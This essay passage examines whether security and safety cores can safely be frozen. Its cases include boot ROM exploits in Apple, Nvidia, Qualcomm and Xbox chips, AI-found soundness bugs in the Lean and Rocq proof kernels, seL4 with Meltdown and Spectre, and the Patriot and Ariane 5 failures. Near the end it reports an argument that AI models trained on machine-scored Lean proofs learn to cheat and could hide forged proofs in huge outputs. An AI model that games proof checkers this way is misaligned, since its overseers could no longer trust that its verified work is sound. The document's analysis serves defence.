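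Sims reports that altered firmware survives a restart, but the attack is described as tethered in the published code, according to VPNCentral's *New usbliter8 BootROM exploit affects older Apple A12 and A13 devices*. usbliter8 does not break the Secure Enclave directly. Paradigm Shift warns that control of the boot ROM opens more ways to attack it, although Security Affairs' *usbliter8 Brings Unpatchable BootROM Exploit to Apple A12 and A13 Devices* notes that nobody had demonstrated one. Paradigm Shift worked with Apple on the timing of the disclosure and advised owners to move to newer hardware, the same advice as in 2019.

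### Nvidia and Qualcomm: one ROM in many products

Unlike Apple, which designs its chips for its own devices, Nvidia and Qualcomm sell theirs to many manufacturers, so one mistake in a ROM can appear in products that have little else in common.

Nintendo began selling the Switch in March 2017, and its boot ROM flaw became public in April 2018. The console uses Nvidia's Tegra X1 chip. In recovery mode, the ROM answered some USB requests by copying as many bytes as the other computer requested, even if the real answer was only two bytes long. An attacker could use the excess to overwrite the ROM's working memory and take control. Temkin, a member of the console-hacking group ReSwitched, believed the flaw affected all Tegra chips older than the X2.

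The ROM also lacked several defences that are common in larger programs. It did not check for overwritten return addresses, place its data at unpredictable locations or stop the processor from running data as code. Temkin supposed that the designers left out the return-address check to reduce complexity and save space. A small core is easier to review, but this one had nothing to contain the error that its reviewers missed.

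For consoles already sold, Temkin wrote that "no solution is proposed". Nvidia could correct small ROM errors at the factory by setting fuses, but a later manufacturing step had locked those fuses. iPhone in Canada's *Security Researchers Find ‘Unpatchable’ Vulnerability in Nintendo Switch Consoles* reported that 14.8 million consoles had the flaw. In remarks quoted by Kotaku Australia (2018), Temkin called immutability "actually a good thing in terms of security", because it also keeps attackers from patching the ROM. That argument depends on the ROM being correct when it leaves the factory.

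fail0verflow's *ShofEL2, a Tegra X1 and Nintendo Switch exploit* reports that the attack exposes all of the console's cryptographic keys. Engadget's *Hackers find an 'unpatchable' way to breach the Nintendo Switch* (2018) noted that the games had their own encryption and that Nintendo might detect hacked consoles and bar them from online play. However, the attack can work without changing anything in the console's built-in storage, and fail0verflow says existing software cannot detect it in that case.

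The Qualcomm flaw, CVE-2026-25262, affects a wider range of hardware. Kaspersky ICS CERT's *KLCERT-25-012* (2026) lists seven series of chips and modems, in all versions. Kaspersky's *Qualcomm vulnerability* (2026) names budget smartphones, car control units, industrial equipment, health monitors, logistics trackers and banking terminals among the products that contain them. People replace many of these less often than phones.

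This attack also enters through a recovery mode, which repairers use to revive dead devices. The ROM receives a repair program in pieces over USB, and a faulty check on those pieces lets an attacker write any data to any address in memory. In *Qualcomm BootROM*, Kozlov and Anufrienko list four assumptions an engineer would make about one of the modem chips: the main processor's ROM runs only verified code, the protected part of the system keeps other software out of the modem's memory, nobody can read the modem's own boot ROM, and that ROM also runs only verified code. The first assumption proved false, and they used their control of the main processor to defeat the other three.

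This chip has no equivalent of Apple's Secure Enclave, and an attacker can get at passwords, files, the camera and the microphone. Kozlov and Anufrienko could not confirm that malicious code survives a complete loss of power. Kaspersky (2026) warns that a compromised device may only simulate a restart, so restarting is a less reliable remedy than cutting all power. Its researchers reported the flaw to Qualcomm in March 2025, and Qualcomm confirmed it the next month and promised to leave it out of future chips. Kaspersky advises owners to keep control of their devices, use authorised repairers and watch for signs of compromise, such as a phone that heats up when idle.

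### The Xbox One and the cost of an attack

Microsoft took more care over the Xbox One's boot ROM than most makers do. Chen (2019) wrote in *Guarding Against Physical Attacks*, the abstract of a Microsoft talk, that people had modified every earlier console to play pirated games. The Xbox One had by then gone nearly six years without a successful attack. That record lasted until March 2026, over 12 years after launch, when the security researcher Markus Gaasedelen presented a method called Bliss.

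Piracy seriously threatens console makers because they sell the machine below cost and earn their money from games. 3mdeb's *Platform Security Summit 2019 impressions. Part 1* (2019) summarises the threat model that Chen presented. The attacker is the console's owner, who has unlimited time and can connect anything to any pin. The system trusts only the main chip and treats everything it reads from memory or disk as suspect. Microsoft wanted hacking a console to cost more than ten games, or about $600, and did not try to stop someone with the tools of a semiconductor manufacturer.

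The boot ROM contained about 19 kilobytes of executable code, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One* (2026). Reviewers had examined it heavily, and its defences included two kinds of signature, a memory protection unit and random delays that made attacks hard to time. Microsoft had made every layer of software replaceable except the boot ROM. RE//verse's *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026) explains that the keys changed with each version of the replaceable software, so breaking one version did not give access to the next.

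Gaasedelen attacked the way the chip executes the code. A voltage glitch is a brief drop in a chip's power supply that makes the processor skip or garble an instruction. Bliss uses two of them in one start-up: the first prevents the ROM from switching on its memory protection, and the second disrupts a copying operation so that the processor jumps into the attacker's data. Each glitch works about once in 100 attempts, so both work about once in 10,000. Finding the right timing took millions of further attempts. When both glitches work, the attacker can run unsigned code at every level and decrypt games and firmware. TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked* (2026) notes that the attack works only on the original version of the console.

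It is unclear whether this was a latent flaw or an outdated threat model. According to RE//verse, Microsoft built the ROM to withstand several targeted glitches, so it had anticipated this kind of attack, and a ROM that fails against two glitches has arguably had a latent flaw since 2013. But the ROM was partly protected because attackers could see almost nothing of what the chip was doing and so could not time their glitches. According to the report quoted by Schneier (2026) in *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked*, Gaasedelen had to develop new tools to observe the hardware. With these, he could infer more about the same chip than an attacker could in 2013, and he used faint signals such as power consumption to time the glitches.

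The ROM may not have failed yet by Microsoft's own standard. TweakTown considers the attack impractical for widespread use, and an owner who only wants free games might still spend less on ten games than on the attack. That could change if others make the method cheaper and more reliable, and Microsoft cannot make the ROM harder to attack in response.

### Time from sale to public break

Most of these flaws stayed out of public view for many years after the devices went on sale.

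| Device | Chip | On sale | Public break | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone 4S | A5 | October 2011 | September 2019 | 8 years |
| iPhone X | A11 | November 2017 | September 2019 | 2 years |
| iPhone XS | A12 | September 2018 | June 2026 | 8 years |
| iPhone 11 | A13 | September 2019 | June 2026 | 7 years |
| Nintendo Switch | Tegra X1 | March 2017 | April 2018 | 1 year |
| Early phones with the Snapdragon 410 | Qualcomm MSM8916 | 2014 | April 2026 | 12 years |
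| Xbox One | Custom AMD chip | November 2013 | March 2026 | 12 years |

Researchers exploited the iPhone X's boot ROM only two years after the phone's release because the flaw was much older than the phone. Apple had carried it over from chip to chip since at least 2011, so researchers had already had six years to find it when the phone went on sale in 2017. The Switch's time from release to exploit is also slightly misleading, since Google had used the same chip, the Tegra X1, in its Pixel C tablet in 2015.

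These times are upper limits on how long the flaws were secret. The group fail0verflow had found the Tegra flaw independently and started a 90-day disclosure period, but someone else's leak ended it two days early. Another group, Team Xecuter, had already announced that it would sell a product for hacking the Switch. Trail of Bits would not have been surprised if the forensics company Cellebrite had been using the checkm8 flaw before anyone published it. The times also don't show how long a boot ROM typically lasts, because the table leaves out every ROM that nobody has publicly broken.

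### Does the need for physical access keep the harm small?

All of these attacks require having the device in hand, so many people conclude that they matter little. According to checkm8's developer, in an interview summarized in *New Unpatchable iPhone Exploit Allows Jailbreaking* (Schneier, 2019), nobody can run checkm8 over a network, even in combination with other exploits, and it is unlikely to help a thief without the passcode read a phone's data. Hatleback and colleagues gave the flaw a base severity of 5.6 out of 10 and observed that people with physical access to a computer can generally get around its software protections anyway.

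This argument works well for ordinary iPhone owners but not for the consoles, whose makers wanted to protect them against their owners. It is also weaker for people whose likely attackers can take the phone away, which is why Trail of Bits addressed its warning to journalists and activists. Kaspersky estimates that an attacker needs only a few minutes with a Qualcomm device, and says they could get that access through, for example, a repair shop, a customs check or a dishonest employee. Someone could also tamper with a device before it reaches its first owner. Banking terminals and trackers on shipping containers are within reach of strangers most of the time.

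Access to one device can also harm others. MITRE's *TID-220*, an entry in a catalogue of threats to embedded devices, describes Siemens industrial controllers whose hardware root of trust contains the same secret material across a product line. An attacker can take the security chip from one controller and use it to produce altered firmware that another will accept as genuine. checkm8 has a milder effect on other devices because it lets researchers use a key inside the chip to decrypt Apple's firmware, including iBoot, and look for further flaws that might not require physical access.

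The iPhone's history is the best evidence on what limits the harm. In 2013, Trail of Bits used the earlier boot ROM attack to try one passcode after another until it got into a phone's data. checkm8 required the same physical access and gave attackers the same kind of control over newer phones, but the Secure Enclave limited how many passcodes they could try and how fast. Apple had designed the Secure Enclave on the assumption that somebody would break the boot ROM again.

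Trail of Bits also recommended a long alphanumeric passcode, so that the data would be hard to reach even if the Secure Enclave's limits failed. Layers of protection help less if they share a flaw. Apple based its T2 security chip on the A10, which has the checkm8 flaw, and Sims notes that checkm8 was later used to bypass the security chips in some Macs.

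## Errors in verified and proof-checking kernels

Microsoft's reviewers examined the Xbox One's 19-kilobyte boot ROM heavily, but a researcher still broke it. Review and testing cannot show that no flaws remain. A mathematical proof can, relative to a specification and a set of assumptions, and a small core is much easier to verify than a large one. A designer might therefore hope to prove that N, the number of latent flaws, is zero, and then freeze the core.

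Proof kernels are a favourable test case for an immutable core, because their specification comes from logic and does not change from year to year, and they have no sensors, keys or clocks. Yet in 2026 people using AI models found a series of errors in the kernels of Rocq and Lean, two widely used proof assistants.

### What a proof kernel does

A proof assistant is a program for writing mathematical proofs in a formal language. Most of it consists of tools that help people find a proof. Errors in these tools do little harm because the tools do not decide whether the proof is valid. In Lean and Rocq (formerly called Coq), these tools write out the complete proof in a simple language, and the kernel checks it step by step. Peano Lab's *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion* describes this as "the tactic engine proposes; the kernel disposes". Sha's verified wrapper around an unverified sorting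 program works the same way.

A kernel is sound if it accepts only valid proofs. One soundness error is usually enough to make it accept any statement at all, because in standard logic everything follows from a contradiction. Suppose that a kernel has accepted both a statement A and its negation, and that someone wants to prove an unrelated statement B:

1. A is true, so "A or B" is true.
2. A is false, so "A or B" can be true only because of B.
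3. Therefore B is true.

Lean has a built-in statement called False that should have no proof. Anyone who proves False can prove any statement or its negation in one more line, so people testing a kernel try to prove False.

Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) gives an example from outside the kernel. Lean has a function that extracts part of a string. If a program requests one byte at an extremely high position, the function should return the empty string according to its logical definition, but the compiled version returned the whole string. A short proof could use both results to conclude that an empty string equals a non-empty one. From that contradiction, it could derive Fermat's Last Theorem, which takes 13 million lines in Anthropic's genuine formal proof.

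The kernel was not at fault in this case. The short proof used an option that adds the compiler to the trusted part of the system. Lean lists this as an extra axiom if the user asks which axioms a proof depends on, but an error in the kernel would not appear in that list.

### The errors found in 2026

In March 2026, Stérin had Claude Opus 4.6 search for proofs of False. The model found seven in Rocq and none in Lean's official kernel. Some of the errors that others found in Lean that summer were probably already present in March, so the lack of findings in Lean may have reflected the model's limits as much as the kernel's quality.

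Lean's developers released a repair on 22 July. Patrick Hulin discovered the error with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol (Lean, 2026). Only a metaprogram, a program inside a Lean file that runs while Lean processes the file, could exploit it. A malicious metaprogram in the same process as the kernel already had more direct ways to get a bad proof accepted. The developers therefore recommend checking possibly dishonest proofs with comparator, a tool that has the proof exported as plain data and checks it away from the program that produced it. The error did not affect comparator.

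Someone used the next error to "disprove" a famous conjecture, and the developers repaired it three days later, on 28 July. They then reviewed the kernel more thoroughly. The notes for version 4.33.0 list twelve changes to the kernel (Lean, 2026). Two were the July repairs, three fixed further soundness errors, one fixed a possible soundness error, and the rest were mostly extra checks. Version 4.33.1 followed on 21 August with more repairs.

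| Released | Error in the official kernel | Works on exported proofs? |
|---|---|---|
| 22 July | Accepted certain definitions containing variables that referred to nothing | No |
| 28 July | Skipped some arguments in nested definitions | Yes |
| 10 August | Failed to recognise some types as logical statements | Yes |
| 10 August | Let a user's names clash with names the kernel generates | No |
| 10 August | Mishandled part of the module system | No |
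| 21 August | Treated some types it could not fully evaluate as ordinary data | Yes |
| 21 August | Gave answers about equality that depended on earlier questions | Yes |

AI models also played a large part in the August discoveries. According to Lean (2026), Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported the equality error using the company's internal models, and an OpenAI agent then built two different exploits from it. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* notes that people have also found soundness errors in Isabelle and many other proof assistants.

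### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture states that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof, written with AI assistance, that the conjecture is false. The proof contained no placeholders for missing steps, and Lean's official kernel accepted it.

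Kumar's proof exploited how the kernel handles inductive types, which are defined by listing the ways to build their values. A tree, for example, might consist of a label and a list of smaller trees. This definition is nested because trees appear inside another type, the list. To process it, the kernel generates an auxiliary type, which is a version of the list type specifically for trees. Some types also have a phantom parameter, which does not appear in the rules for building their values. When such a type appeared in a nested definition, the auxiliary type omitted the phantom parameter, and the kernel never checked what the user had supplied for it. Kumar's proof supplied an invalid expression for that parameter.

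Lean's ordinary front end checks these arguments and would have rejected the definition. The proof used a metaprogram to send the definition directly to the kernel, bypassing that check.

In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, skybrian quotes at length from the account of the repair that Lean's developers published. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the Collatz proof to a small proof of False and reported it. The developers wrote a fix within an hour. Joachim Breitner reviewed it and suggested improvements, and the developers released new versions of Lean the same day.

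The proof had also passed nanoda, an independent checker that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. nanoda checked the argument that the official kernel skipped, but it had an unrelated error. When it checked projections, which are expressions that pick out one field of a record, it did not verify the name of the record's type. The proof's invalid expression was a projection of this kind, so nanoda accepted the expression that the official kernel had not checked.

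Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda error, and Bailey had fixed it about a week before Gopinathan's report, so only an out-of-date copy of nanoda accepted the proof. Kumar believed the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report. Breitner suggested that models capable of finding such errors had recently become available and that different people were finding the errors at about the same time.

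### What a frozen kernel would still accept

If Lean's developers had declared the kernel immutable on 21 July, every error in the table would have become permanent. A user with comparator could have blocked three of them, but a forged proof could still have used any of the other four.

The Lean Kernel Arena, a website that runs proof checkers on a shared set of tests, includes both the current official kernel and an archived one, version 4.28.0. Its *Test "rec-missing-ih"* is a proof of False based on the equality error. The current kernel rejects the proof, but the archived kernel accepts it in 65 milliseconds.

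The equality error came from an attempt to save time. A kernel constantly has to decide whether two expressions are equal, and Lean's method sometimes misses an equality but should never accept a false one. The official kernel stored its positive results by grouping equal expressions. If it had found that A equals B and that B equals C, it put all three in one group and would then report that A equals C without checking. This is correct for true equality, but the kernel's own check would have rejected A and C as equal if run on that pair alone.

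The forged proof used this difference while the kernel was generating an induction rule. The kernel counted a certain argument as part of the induction in one pass but not in another. The finished rule therefore took four inputs according to its type but used only three when it ran, and the proof derived False from that mismatch. Each stored answer was right by itself, and the method for comparing expressions was sound. The error appeared only when two reasonable pieces of code worked together, as with the 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD.

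A frozen kernel with these errors would still be useful for honest work. The repaired kernel accepts all of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, so the errors had not let false theorems into the library. An honest mathematician is very unlikely to write a definition with an invalid expression in a phantom parameter. The errors matter when a proof's author wants to exploit the kernel or will use any shortcut that gets a proof accepted, and the designers of a safety core have to assume such an author.

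### Several independent checkers

One reply is that users shouldn't rely on a single kernel. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of Lean's kernel in several languages, and that an error in one version is unlikely to appear in another. One of these versions, nanoda, rejects the forged proof described above, although it was written for the same logic.

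The number of checkers has grown quickly. In February 2026, Breitner counted five separate checkers in the Lean Kernel Arena (Bailey and Breitner, 2026, chat archive). By late November, the arena listed 36 entries, including checkers written in COBOL, Fortran and TeX, a typesetting language. Version 4.35.0 of the official kernel rejected all 97 invalid proofs in the test set. Nearly half of those tests are tutorial cases that exercise single features of Lean's logic, and many of the others record known errors, so a perfect score is weak evidence about errors that nobody has found yet.

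The 36 entries are also not all independent, since several are versions of the same program compiled for different systems. lean4lean, a checker written in Lean itself, had the same error as the official kernel in the Collatz case because its author had adapted that part of the code from the official kernel. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* calls it "not really an independent implementation". Separate authors can also make the same mistake. nanoda accepted a forged proof based on one of the August errors, although the developers believe that lean4lean did not have this error. AI could create a new source of shared mistakes, because a model that writes several checkers may get the same rule wrong in each. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "vow-lean-kernel"* describes a checker written entirely by AI agents.

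A forged proof that fools several checkers must exploit an error in each of them within one file. The Collatz case shows that combining the errors can be easy. The official kernel ignored the contents of the phantom parameter, so a forger could put anything there that fooled another checker. Lean (2026) warned users about this and advised them to update nanoda along with Lean.

The earlier survival model can estimate how much several frozen checkers would help. With the same invented numbers, a single checker has a 30% chance of lasting 20 years without a known flaw. If the owner freezes three independent checkers and accepts a proof only when all three do, the chance that at least one still has no known flaw is 1 − (1 − 0.30)³, or about 66%. But if the discovery rate rises tenfold after year 10, the chance is about 0.1% for a single checker and about 0.4% for three. Real checkers are less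 independent than this, but the calculation suggests that most of the benefit of using several checkers comes from repairing each one when someone finds a flaw in it, which leaves a forger little time to find flaws in all of them.

### Checkers with their own proofs

Another reply is to verify the kernel itself. Kumar helped write Candle, a version of the older proof assistant HOL Light that checks proofs in a simpler logic than Lean's. He released the Collatz proof while launching a company that uses Candle. He and his co-developers used a different proof assistant to prove that Candle, down to its machine code, accepts only valid theorems. An error like the skipped phantom parameter would have prevented them from completing that proof.

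Lean's logic is richer, and verifying a checker for it has taken longer. *Lean4Lean* (2024) reported proofs of correctness for parts of the kernel, and the work had already exposed one soundness error. Mathematicians have an argument on paper that Lean's logic is consistent if standard set theory with some additional axioms is consistent. Nobody had turned this argument into a machine-checked proof by January 2026, according to *Lean4Lean Mechanizing the Metatheory of Lean* (2026). The lean4lean program was therefore only partly verified when the Collatz error was found in it, and inductive types were among the parts the proof did not yet cover.

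By November, two Lean checkers, con-leche and con-ron, had formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. The arena's results are consistent with this, since neither accepts any of the 97 invalid proofs. They decline a few tests that use features they do not support.

Verification cannot remove every assumption. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent logic of this strength cannot prove its own consistency, so a proof that a checker is sound must assume something beyond the checker's own logic. Another program also has to check that proof. These assumptions are much less likely to fail than a few thousand lines of ordinary code, so if designers must freeze a proof checker, a verified one is the best choice, though it would still depend on a compiler, an operating system and a processor.

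### How Lean kept its users' trust

Four months after the Collatz affair, mathematicians relied on Lean for a far more important result. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's AI model Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, far too many for people to read. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that both the statement and the proof were correct, in a declaration quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

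The communities checked an exported copy that could not run any code, using the official kernel, con-leche, con-ron and other checkers. Andrew Sutherland of MIT kept a public log. Citing that log, unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that nanoda and con-leche accepted the complete export, and that the five main theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms. lean4lean accepted all 175,187 modules, according to *Гипотеза Римана* (2026). On 22 November, the official kernel was still running its second check, which covered the full export.

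A kernel can confirm only that the file proves the statement it contains. If the file had contained an easier statement under the name "Riemann hypothesis", every checker would have accepted a valid proof of it. The communities therefore used two separate tools to compare Alpöge's statement with the definition already in Mathlib.

The kernel that checked this proof was several versions newer than the one that had accepted the false Collatz disproof. Mathematicians trusted it because its developers had repaired the known errors in public rather than leaving the kernel unchanged, because other checkers agreed with it, and because anyone could rerun all the checkers.

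It is uncertain how long checking Lean proofs with comparator will work against more capable AI. In September, a security specialist with experience in formal verification and a programmer who works on Mathlib bet $256 on it. The security specialist wins if, within a year, someone posts a flawed AI-generated Lean proof that passes comparator, and at least two experienced Lean programmers who examine and discuss it need at least 48 hours to discover the flaw. The flaw could be an error in Lean or a subtly wrong statement of the theorem.

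The security specialist argued that companies are training models on Lean proofs because a program can score them automatically, and that models trained this way tend to learn to cheat. A capable enough model could hide a forged proof in millions of lines that nobody will read. Attackers can also exploit the physics of a chip to compromise software whose code is correct, as in Rowhammer, which changes bits in memory by repeatedly reading nearby ones.

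The programmer also expected AI to find more soundness errors, but doubted that a forged proof would go undetected if experts examined it for two days. Lean gives its users many ways to inspect a proof, and a trick that works on the kernel tends to fail elsewhere. For instance, writing the invalid Collatz definition back out as ordinary Lean code produces an error before the definition reaches the kernel. Forgeries also need unusual commands that people can search for, and an exported proof is inert data, so experts can safely examine it for as long as they like.

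The programmer has the better argument about mathematics, where believing a false theorem for three days does little harm. The argument is weaker for an automatic safety core, which might act on a forged proof within seconds, before any expert has looked at it. Even if experts find the forgery the same afternoon, they can't repair a frozen kernel.

### What lies underneath a proof

Errors can also occur in the code beneath the kernel. Lean 4.33.1 fixed a counter that tracked the number of references to an object in memory. The counter was a signed 32-bit number, so it overflowed after about two billion references, and an attacker could use the resulting memory corruption to prove False. The attack needed at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, so the error was harmless on machines with less. A frozen kernel on such a machine would have become vulnerable when moved to one with enough memory.

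An experiment from April 2026 shows that errors can remain just outside the code a proof covers. AI agents had written lean-zip, a file-compression program, and proved in Lean that decompressing a compressed file returns the original. The experimenter removed the proofs and had a Claude agent attack the program. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports that more than 105 million test runs found no memory errors in the verified code, but did find a crash in the unverified code that reads archive headers and a serious memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses.

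The runtime reserved 24 + n bytes of memory to store n bytes. If n was 2⁶⁴ − 1, the largest number a 64-bit machine can hold, the sum wrapped around to 23. The program tried to read up to 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes into a space of 23. A 156-byte compressed file could trigger this. The proof about lean-zip was still correct, because a working runtime was one of its assumptions.

The seL4 microkernel is the best-known example of a verified core with this problem. Its developers completed the main proof in 2009, showing that the kernel's roughly 9,000 lines of C behave exactly as specified. This rules out buffer overflows and many other common flaws. They later proved that, in a correctly configured system, one program cannot alter another's data or learn its secrets without permission. All of these proofs rely on a hardware model that leaves out timing.

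In January 2018, researchers published two attacks, Meltdown and Spectre, that exploit hardware behavior such models omit. Modern processors save time by executing instructions before determining whether those instructions should run. If they should not have run, the processor cancels their results, but they still leave traces in the cache, a small, fast memory that holds recently used data.

Meltdown works on many Intel processors and some others. A program tries to read a byte of the operating system's memory, which the processor should forbid. Before the processor blocks the read, it has already fetched the byte, used it to choose one of 256 locations in the attacker's own memory, and loaded that location into the cache. It then cancels everything except the change to the cache. The attacker times a read of each location, and the fastest one reveals the byte. Spectre instead makes the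 processor mispredict which way another program will branch, so that the other program briefly runs instructions that leave similar traces of its own secrets.

Neither attack contradicted any seL4 theorem. In both the model and the real processor, the forbidden read fails and the attacker's registers and memory contain no secret. The secret leaks through a difference in timing. A user who had not read the published assumptions could still have expected protection that an affected processor did not provide.

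In terms of the earlier conditional, C still met S under A, but the assumption that the model contained every channel was false. It had been false since the first seL4 system went into use, long before the attacks became public. In 2018, K(t) changed because attackers learned to use this gap, while the processors stayed the same.

seL4's developers responded to Meltdown by adding an option that keeps most of the kernel's memory out of the processor's address map while other programs run, so there is little left to read. Owners of affected machines could install this version only because seL4 is not immutable. Ordinary timing channels are harder to close. The kernel has to clear or divide the cache and similar parts of the processor whenever it switches between programs that should not communicate, and it has to make each switch take the same time. Some processors have internal state that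 no software can clear, and on those even a perfect kernel cannot stop the leak.

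## When the core's model of the world stops being true

The hardware model behind seL4's proofs was incomplete from the start. Other models are accurate enough when a core enters service but become wrong later, because brakes wear out or the machine is put to a new use. Runtime assurance depends heavily on such models. Its monitor checks commands against a world model, which is a built-in description of the machine and its surroundings. Freezing the core also freezes this description.

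Zheng and colleagues recommend Simplex partly because no evidence gathered before deployment can guarantee that a system will encounter only behaviour its designers anticipated. But their runtime monitor gets its thresholds from earlier tests and its safety constraints from earlier verification, so it also depends on what engineers knew in advance.

### How a monitor computes its safe region

The mathematics is simplest when the model is linear. Let x be a list of numbers that describe how far the machine is from its desired state, such as its errors in angle and speed, and let u be the command to its motors. For each control cycle, the model predicts

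x(next) = Ax + Bu,

where the matrix A describes how the machine moves by itself and B describes the effect of a command. The backup controller calculates its command from the state as u = Fx. Under the backup, the next state is therefore Mx, where M = A + BF.

The engineer then looks for a matrix P that makes xᵀPx a kind of squared distance from the desired state. It must be positive for every x except zero, and it must fall in every cycle while the backup is in control:

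xᵀMᵀPMx < xᵀPx for every x other than zero.

If P meets this condition, a machine that starts in the region {x : xᵀPx ≤ 1} stays there under the backup, because xᵀPx decreases at every step until the machine reaches the desired state. With two state variables, the region is an ellipse. The engineer scales P so that the whole region lies within the machine's safety limits and the backup never needs more force than the motors can deliver.

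While the machine runs, the monitor uses A and B to predict the state a proposed command would lead to, and accepts the command only if that state is in the region. If the predicted state is outside the region, the backup can recover from the current state, which is still inside it.

Researchers have extended this approach to more complicated machines. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) describes a method that takes the machine's dynamics, its safety boundary and a recovery deadline, and produces a set of backup controllers for different sampling periods. The guarantee depends on how accurate the engineer's description of the dynamics is.

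The proof depends on M. If wear or a new load changes the real matrices to A′ and B′, the backup takes the machine to (A′ + B′F)x, and the condition on P no longer ensures that the distance falls.

In an invented example, a machine has a single state variable x and the model x(next) = 1.2x + u, so without any command u its error grows by 20% per cycle. The backup uses u = −0.7x, which halves the error each cycle. With P = 1, the safe region runs from −1 to 1. If the motor weakens and delivers only a fraction b of each command, the next state under the backup is (1.2 − 0.7b)x. The error still shrinks as long as b is above about 0.29, so the backup can tolerate losing about 71% of the motor's strength. At b = 0.2, the error grows by 6% per cycle. Starting from 0.95, the machine leaves the safe region in one cycle, although the model predicts that the backup will bring it to 0.475.

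The monitor becomes unreliable before the backup does. At b = 0.5, the backup still works, but the monitor can accept an unsafe command. Suppose the state is 0.9 and the primary controller proposes u = −0.1. The monitor predicts a next state of 0.98 and accepts the command. The weakened motor delivers only half of it, and the state reaches 1.03, outside the machine's limits.

### A braking rule with worn brakes

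A rule for a self-driving car works in a similar way. Suppose that a frozen core requires the gap to a stationary obstacle to be at least

vt + v²/(2a),

where v is the car's speed, t is the reaction time and a is the deceleration of the brakes. The first term is the distance the car travels before it starts braking, and the second is its braking distance. At v = 30 m/s (108 km/h), with t = 0.5 s and a = 7 m/s², the required gap is 15 + 64 = 79 m.

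If worn brakes or a wet road reduce the real deceleration to 4 m/s², the car needs about 128 m to stop (15 m before braking starts and 112.5 m while braking). The core still allows 79 m, which leaves 64 m for braking, so the car reaches the obstacle at √(30² − 2 × 4 × 64.3), or about 20 m/s (71 km/h). In general, if the core assumes a deceleration of a and the real one is a lower value a′, the car hits the obstacle at v√(1 − a′/a). Here a′/a is 4/7, so the car still has 43% of its kinetic energy at impact.

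The rule reports no fault because its measurements of the speed and the gap are correct, and a is a constant in the code. The weak deceleration becomes measurable once the car brakes hard, but by then the car can't brake any harder.

### The Patriot battery at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, a Patriot air-defence battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to track an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit an army barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. Like a monitor, the Patriot compares measurements with a built-in prediction, though it is a weapon and not a safety core. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, traced the failure to an error in how the computer handled time.

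After the Patriot's radar detected a possible Scud, the system predicted where the missile would be next and processed only the signals from that area, called the range gate. The prediction used the missile's speed and the time. The system's clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers, and the computer converted the count into seconds with 24 bits of precision. Since one tenth has no exact binary form, the result was too low by about one ten-millionth of a second per count. After 100 hours, or 3.6 million counts, the error was about a third of a second.

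| Hours of continuous operation | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The system cannot track a Scud once the gate has shifted by 50% or more, which happens after about 20 hours of operation. The battery at Dhahran had been running for over 100 hours.

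The Patriot was designed to defend Europe against aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about Mach 2, and to operate for only a few hours in one place to avoid detection. In Saudi Arabia, batteries stayed in fixed positions and faced missiles flying at about Mach 5. The gate's shift is proportional to both the running time and the target's speed, so the effects of the two changes multiplied. After eight hours, the gate would have shifted about 22 metres for a target at Mach 2, instead of 55 metres for one at Mach 5.

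The Patriot was also not immutable. The Army modified its software six times during the conflict. On 11 February, the Patriot project office received Israeli data showing a 20% shift after eight hours. Israeli commanders had attached data recorders to their batteries, but American commanders had decided against it because they feared the recorders might shut the system down. The office released corrected software on 16 February, but wartime transport was slow, and the software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

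The soldiers could have prevented the failure without the new software by switching the system off and on, which took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock to zero. Even the operators of an immutable system could have done that. But the soldiers needed to know how often to do it. GAO found that Army officials had not used the Israeli data to work out the 20-hour limit, because they assumed that nobody ran a battery for so long. On 21 February, the officials warned users about "very long run times" without giving a number. When a counter overflows on a known date, its owners at least have a deadline, but when a Patriot would reach its limit depended on how people used it.

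### Ariane 5

A model can also become wrong because engineers move a component to a different machine. On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up and exploded about 40 seconds into its flight sequence. In *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board traced the loss to the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's orientation and movement. The system's software was almost the same as on the older Ariane 4.

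Part of this software aligned the sensors before launch. On Ariane 4, it kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off. If a countdown stopped in its last seconds, this let the crew restart it without repeating the alignment, which took 45 minutes or more. The feature had been used once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and didn't need it, but the engineers kept it "for commonality reasons". The Board presumed they thought it unwise to change software that had worked well.

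The alignment software converted a number related to horizontal velocity into an integer. Engineers had found seven variables whose conversion could fail. They protected four of them and left the other three, including this one, unprotected to keep the computer below 80% of its capacity. They reasoned that these three were either physically limited or had a large safety margin. On Ariane 4's trajectory, the number never came close to the limit. Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast, and the conversion failed.

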